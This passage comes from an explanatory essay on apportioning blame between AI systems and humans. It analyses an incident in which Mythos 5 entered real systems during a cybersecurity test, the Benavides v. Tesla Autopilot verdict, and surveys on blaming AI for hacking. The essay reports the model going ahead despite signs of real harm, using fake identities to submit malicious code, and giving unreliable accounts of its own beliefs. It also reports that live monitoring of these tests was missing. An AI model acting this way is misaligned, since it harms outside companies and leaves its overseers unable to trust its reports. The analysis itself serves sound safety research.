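| Parties are Mythos 5 and all the humans together | 50% | 50% |

Across these versions, the AI system's share ranges from about 5% to 50%. The second and third rows use a simulated replication in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.7 did so in 22%. They also assume that a replacement would have depended on the statement in the same way as Mythos 5. The simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates may be higher than they would be in an ordinary test.

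Opus 4.7 is a defensible baseline because Anthropic could have tested it instead, but in another of the four incidents it attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models did much the same in one of Irregular's tests after being given internet access by mistake. A developer could use such cases to argue that any capable model would have caused harm, which would push its own model's share of responsibility towards zero. The cases do show that the problem is widespread, but they are a weak excuse because a model that stopped would still have prevented the harm.

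In the fourth row, a worse monitor perversely raises the AI system's share. If no available monitor could have caught the run, Anthropic's failure to use one didn't contribute to the harm. But Anthropic could have built a better monitor before the incident, as it did afterwards, so the blocking monitor is the fairer default.

The extra decision in the fifth row could be about training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. It released the other, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls that choice a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning where 1 is best, a checkpoint trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But this checkpoint was not the version Anthropic rejected, so the comparison does not show that the rejected version would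 have stopped.

### What each party knew or should have known

Mythos 5's degree of blame depends on which of its probability estimates the analyst uses. When researchers paused the run shortly after the model committed to its plan and asked how likely the target was to be real, it answered 5%. Publishing would have made the model responsible to degree 1 if the target was real and 0 if not, so its degree of blame is 0.05. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, it gave a lower estimate of 2% or less, which reduces its degree of blame to 0.02 or less.

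Those answers are unreliable evidence of what the model believed. In a separate set of questions, it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time by default and 27% of the time when told that its answer was private. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence from the run to other copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of them. If we use 0.79 as a proxy for the probability the model should have assigned to the target being real, its degree of blame is 0.79.

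That substitution is rough, since the proportion of evidence that looks real is not the probability that a target is real. It may also be unfair to the model, because the other copies saw each piece of evidence without the context of the run, which included the operators' statement that there was no internet. Some of the gap between 1% and 79% could come from the model relying on that statement rather than from biased reasoning. Giving the copies the original prompt along with each piece of evidence would separate the two explanations.

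Other evidence suggests that the prompt cannot explain the whole gap. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with the original prompt still in place, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in as many as 88% of sampled answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero, even though the evidence that the systems were real had grown and should have made a reasonable agent more concerned about such effects.

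Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Both therefore have little blame if they are judged by what they actually believed. But Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It had relied largely on how the environment was configured as its only layer of defence, and generally reviewed only a sample of such tests afterwards. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems from the same company's environment in January, months before the other incidents, but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

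Anthropic's decision not to monitor these tests live applied to thousands of runs at once, so the analyst should judge it by the chance of harm across all of them. That chance was far higher than the chance for any one run. The July review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had entered real systems, or about one in 23,500. Someone who had known that rate would have put Anthropic's degree of blame for leaving any one run unmonitored at about 0.00004, which would make the decision look trivial.

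The published record contains much less about what Irregular should have known. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies but does not say who had agreed to check it. The AI system's share stays the same in the three-party version if either company could have closed the connection, but outsiders cannot yet compare the two companies' blame.

### Comparison with Anthropic's judgement

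In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. It changed its verdict in September, judging that Mythos 5 had been misaligned in that it had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had recklessly pursued its task despite the possible harm. The company did not find that the model had goals of its own or had tried to hide its actions.

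Both accounts of the Mythos 5 incident describe the same chain of events, so the but-for causes and shares don't change. The evidence about how the model had interpreted its surroundings did change, and that bears on blame. The September judgement is therefore compatible with any of the shares in the table. Even if the model was badly misaligned, its share of the responsibility could still be only a quarter, because three human decisions were also necessary.

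Press accounts can make the two verdicts seem more opposed than they are. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said that the cause was not a model deciding to break out, and quoted Anthropic on the misconfiguration. Mythos 5 did not have to break out of anything, but its decision to go ahead was as much a but-for cause as the open connection, so an account that mentions only one of them is incomplete.

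To call a model misaligned is to make a claim about how it tends to behave, so reruns are better evidence than one outcome. For example, in July Anthropic credited an unreleased research model with stopping on its own once it recognised a real company. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. The original stop may have been lucky, and a single harmful run could likewise be unlucky.

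The AISI tests make bad luck an unlikely explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reported that Anthropic also judged the model's behaviour in that case severe, citing its use of fake identities to submit malicious code. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so the misconfiguration in Irregular's environment cannot explain the behaviour there. The AISI case supports Anthropic's September judgement more strongly than its July one.

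More evidence could settle several of the remaining disagreements:

- Rerunning the whole test with the statement removed, and again with an instruction not to use the internet, would show how much the statement mattered.
- Running the rejected version of Mythos 5 through the same test would help to show whether the training decision mattered.
- Records of what Anthropic and Irregular had agreed would show who was supposed to check the connection. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate and will have access to transcripts and staff.

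The reruns would need a simulated internet, and a model that behaves recklessly in a convincing simulation might be more careful outside it. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they stated, correctly, that the environment was fake. Even thousands of reruns would therefore leave some doubt about W.

Experiments cannot settle whether to compare Mythos 5 with a model that stops, with Opus 4.7 or with itself, or whether to treat Mythos 5 and Anthropic as separate parties. A company whose database the model entered would have little reason to separate them when seeking compensation, because Anthropic trained the model, wrote the prompt and commissioned the test. Engineers deciding what to repair need the distinction, because closing the connection would have prevented this incident but would not have made Mythos 5 less likely to go ahead the next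 time it found an open connection.

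## How juries and survey respondents divide responsibility

Juries regularly divide responsibility for accidents without using a formula. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami did so in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had been standing with her beside the SUV. The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

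### What the jury's percentages divide

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns a percentage to each party whose fault contributed to the harm, and each defendant pays its percentage of the compensation. In the broken bottle case, by contrast, the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from either person. The jury assigned McGee a percentage even though he was not a defendant. He had already settled with the victims' side (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025).

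Autopilot received no percentage because software is not a legal party. Its behaviour mattered only as evidence about Tesla's design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three safeguards that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

- a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
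- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane.

The plaintiffs also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The verdict therefore divides fault between a driver and a manufacturer, without giving the AI system a separate share. If a court applied the same rule to the lost payment, the agent's conduct would count towards the percentage of fault assigned to its developer or to the company that deployed it.

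The amounts below come from a motion that Tesla (2025) filed after the trial.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for all the harm | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | $42.57 million |
| McGee's 67%, which Tesla does not have to pay | $86.43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total Tesla has to pay | $242.57 million |

How much a defendant pays for a given share of fault also depends on who was hurt. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. If McGee had been the one suing, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most American states, according to Marquette University Law School. Tesla would then have paid no compensation for its 33% share, although its conduct would have been the same.

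### What the formal measures give for the crash

Let D = 1 if McGee drives without watching the road, and S = 1 if the car lacks a safeguard that would have prevented the crash. If the crash, O, needed both, then O = D ∧ S, and each party has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/2.

There is little doubt about D, since McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. The parties disagree about S. Tesla argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, partly because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs' experts testified that better safeguards and warnings would have prevented it.

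This is a dispute about Tesla's default action. If the default is to sell the safest car available at the time, and Tesla is right about those cars, its design made no difference. If the default is to add the missing safeguards, the design may have been a but-for cause. Florida law limits the choice of default because, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out, it judges a design by the technical knowledge at the time of manufacture. But a safeguard can be technically possible before any manufacturer sells it, so that rule does not settle which default to use.

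Suppose a better design would have prevented the crash with probability p, either by stopping the car or by getting McGee to watch the road. Tesla's Shapley share is then p/2.

| What Tesla is assumed to have done instead | McGee's share | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Sold a car that would also have crashed | 100% | 0 |
| Used a design with a 66% chance of preventing the crash | 67% | 33% |
| Used a design certain to prevent the crash | 50% | 50% |
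| Same, if any of the three safeguards was enough and each omission counts separately | 25% | 75% |

The second row matches the verdict, but there is no evidence that the jury reasoned this way. Jurors can also consider how badly each party behaved, which the Shapley value does not measure. McGee was speeding and ran a stop sign, which is reason enough to assign him more than half of the responsibility even if the crash would not have happened without both parties.

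### Punitive damages and the appeal

The jury's percentages reduced the compensation Tesla owed but not the punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Tesla therefore owes 74% of the combined $329 million in awards, although the jury assigned it only 33% of the fault.

In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation objects that a $200 million punishment has no legal basis when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. This confuses Tesla's share of responsibility with whether its conduct deserved punishment. A company that knowingly sold a dangerous product could deserve punishment even if a careless driver contributed more to the crash. The better objection is that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough. By Tesla's account, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of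 recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and a state appeals court found earlier in 2025 that nearly identical evidence fell short. At trial, the plaintiffs had emphasised earlier crashes and Tesla's exaggerated claims about Autopilot.

The percentages could still limit the punitive damages. Florida caps these at three times the compensation, and Tesla argues that this means only its own share of the compensation, $42.57 million, which would make the cap $127.71 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, and the $200 million award would stand. Tesla gives the example of a defendant who is 1% responsible for a $300,000 loss and would owe $3,000 in compensation, but could face $900,000 in punitive damages if the cap were based on the whole loss. On Tesla's reading, the jury would have had to find it about 52% responsible for the cap to allow $200 million.

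In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal, she found that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where its supporters filed briefs in July 2026. The issues on appeal are whether the finding of liability violates Florida product-liability law and whether the punitive award violates Florida law or the Constitution.

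### Rating an AI and its user

Unlike a single jury verdict, experiments can show which features of a case affect people's judgments, because they can vary one feature at a time. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies with British and American participants. Each participant read a story in which an AI system and a user named Henry Brown contributed to the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. The two parties' ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

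In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the accounts. They gave the AI a causal rating of 80.4 and Brown 42.2. They also blamed the AI more, 78.4 against 45. The second study repeated this story with a new group and added two other stories, with just over 50 people reading each.

| What happened | Causal rating of the user | Causal rating of the AI |
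|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Chockler and Halpern's measure gives both parties a degree of responsibility of 1 in all three stories if both were necessary for the losses. The respondents, however, judged the stories differently depending on who had chosen the crime. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference, even though choosing it gave the AI much more independence.

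In the first row, respondents rated Brown 20 points higher than the AI as a cause of the losses, though they thought the losses about equally unlikely without Brown (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22). Beliefs about what would have happened otherwise therefore do not explain these ratings.

The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table combines its results with those of the second study.

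| Role | Rating when a human has it | Rating when an AI has it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carries out an order to hack | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asks only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chooses to hack when asked for money | 92.7 | 79.5 |

The human's rating was 13 to 26 points higher in every role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions. This could explain the second row, but it explains the last row less well, because there the AI chose the crime by itself.

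### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the story where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had learned from tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks and had released it anyway. In the story where he asked only for money, the developer had not tested the AI adequately. The fifth study left out the developer and described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. About 80 people read each story.

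| Request | Parties in the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | User and AI | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| Money | User, AI and developer | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Money | User and two AI components | 25.0 | 68.7 (model), 78.4 (tool) | – |
| Hacking | User and AI | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| Hacking | User, AI and developer | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Hacking | User and two AI components | 88.7 | 51.8 (model), 56.7 (tool) | – |

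When Brown had asked only for money, adding the developer lowered Brown's causal rating by 13 points but did not significantly change the AI's. The drop is surprising because the new story also said that Brown had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made him look worse. Respondents rated the developer about as high as the AI, even though the developer had done nothing on the day of the hacking. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against the worry that autonomous AI will create a "responsibility gap" in which people hold no human responsible.

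Splitting the AI halved Brown's rating, from 50.9 to 25.0. Shapley shares move in the same direction, since counting the AI as two parties cuts the user's share from 1/2 to 1/3. But the user's Shapley share would fall in both versions of the story, whereas respondents didn't lower Brown's rating when he had ordered the hacking.

The effect on the AI is less clear. The paper reports that splitting the AI into two components lowered its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating of the language model alone, and the average for the two components is 73.5. Comparisons between studies are also less certain because the researchers recruited each group separately. Participants were 38 years old on average in the second study and 45 in the fifth.

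### Who is responsible when a human and an AI share the driving?

*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) tested whether a formula could predict such ratings. Fifty participants watched animated commutes in which a human and an AI took turns driving a car across a grid. The human knew which roads were closed, the AI knew where traffic was congested, and neither knew about accidents. During the drive, the AI asked whether to switch drivers, and the human decided. The car arrived late in all 16 trials, and participants rated each driver's responsibility from 0 to 100.

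The trials came in pairs. Both commutes in a pair looked the same, but traffic differed on a road not taken, so the opposite decision would have got the car there on time in only one of them. On average, participants held the human 6.5 points more responsible in that trial. The 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the counterfactual affected judgments of responsibility.

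The researchers' formula for the human's responsibility combined how likely the opposite decision was to have succeeded with how much one would have expected the human to make that decision, given what they knew. They compared the formula with a simple model that used only the time each driver had spent in control. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the average ratings.

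| Driver rated | Time in control | Researchers' formula |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| AI | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Participants seem to have judged the human by the decision about who drove, and the AI by how much it drove. This may be partly because only the human could make that decision. Ratings of the AI also varied little between trials, so there was less variation for a model to explain.

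These correlations describe averages, and individuals differed widely. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared six models of the human's responsibility. The model based on time in control was the best fit for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full formula was the best fit for only three. A measure can therefore predict a group's average rating well without describing how most of its members think.

### Earlier tests on human teams

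Chockler and Halpern's measure did better in games played by teams. In *Spreading the Blame* (2010), Gerstenberg and Lagnado had participants count triangles in complex diagrams alongside three computer players and then assign responsibility for the group's result. Different groups of participants had different rules for combining the players' answers into a result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the ratings best of those tested. Participants assigned a player less responsibility when others had made the same outcome more secure, as the 1/(k + 1) formula does.

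Later experiments found two influences on people's judgements that the formula leaves out. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado reported in *Finding Fault* (2012) that people consider how many different ways a player's action could have become decisive. The formula counts only the shortest way, an objection Baier and colleagues also raise. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (2013), the same three researchers found that ratings depended both on how important a player had seemed before anyone acted and on whether the player made a difference in the end. People therefore appear to mix prospective and retrospective responsibility when they judge a single outcome, while the formal measures treat the two separately.

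In these games, everyone had the same kind of task and nobody committed a crime. The measure's success there does not carry over to the bank-hacking stories, where the parties differed in their intentions and in how freely they seemed to act.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The "liability sink" described earlier is the legal counterpart.

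McGee fits the pattern only partly. Marquette University Law School describes a "blame the driver" strategy in Tesla's litigation, which would have put all the fault on him. But McGee could have avoided the crash by watching the road, and his 67% share of the fault is not obviously more than he deserved. A payment reviewer who has ten seconds per invoice and no way to check account numbers fits the pattern more clearly.

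Survey respondents do not always blame the nearest human. When Brown asked only for money, respondents blamed the AI more than him. In the driving experiment, participants held the human more responsible than the AI across the trials, but that human had the final say over who drove. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, which found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes. Carro and Lagnado cite other studies of automated vehicles that found the opposite.

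To identify a moral crumple zone, one has to show both that a person receives much of the blame and that they had little control. Surveys of blame can't establish the second, but a prospective measure such as ResQu can help. Suppose a reviewer almost always copies the AI, has a ResQu share of 0.03 and could not have recognised the fraud. If managers still assign the reviewer most of the blame, the difference is evidence that the blame is misplaced. Asking the reviewer how much they contributed would not be a reliable substitute for the measure, although in the ResQu experiment people's sense of their own contribution did rise and fall with the predicted share.

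### When disagreement counts against a measure

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility fails as a description of the bank-hacking ratings, but their degree of blame does better. Treating the foreseeability ratings as probabilities gives Brown a degree of blame of 0.38 and the AI 0.68 in the first study, where respondents rated their blame at 45 and 78.4. In the second study, when Brown ordered the hacking, the figures are 0.81 and 0.52, against ratings of 86.7 and 47.4.

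This fit is only suggestive, because respondents who had already decided to blame the AI might have rated the harm as more foreseeable to it. It also fails once the developer is included. When Brown ordered the hacking, respondents thought the developer was better able than Brown to foresee the losses (80.8 against 71.3) but blamed Brown more (87.5 against 77.8). Brown intended the crime, and Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions out.

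How accurately a measure describes people's judgments of responsibility matters to a lawyer who wants to predict a verdict. Carro and Lagnado note that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. A company could be badly wrong if it expects a jury to divide a loss equally on the grounds that every action was necessary for it.

A measure of how responsibility *should* be divided can be right even when most people disagree with it. Brown's rating fell by half when the story described the AI's components, although he made the same request and the same kind of hacking followed. If a measure matched that pattern, a defendant could reduce its share by describing the AI in more detail. The Shapley value already has this weakness, and it is still a weakness even though respondents seem to share it.

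Ordinary judgements still matter because the formal definitions of cause were built to match intuitions about cases such as Suzy and Billy. A judgement deserves more weight if people keep it when the same facts are described differently and it does not depend on a mistaken belief about who could have done what. A disagreement between ordinary judgements and a formal measure may also show that the causal model is missing something. Respondents who rated an obedient AI less responsible than an obedient human may have assumed that the AI could not refuse. If so, the two cases need different default actions, and a measure that treats them alike is using the wrong model.

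Researchers could check this by telling respondents that the AI could refuse illegal orders and often did. If the gap between the human and the AI disappeared, the original ratings probably reflected a belief about control that the causal model should include. If respondents still rated the human higher for the same choice with the same freedom to refuse, there would be little reason to change the measure to match their ratings.
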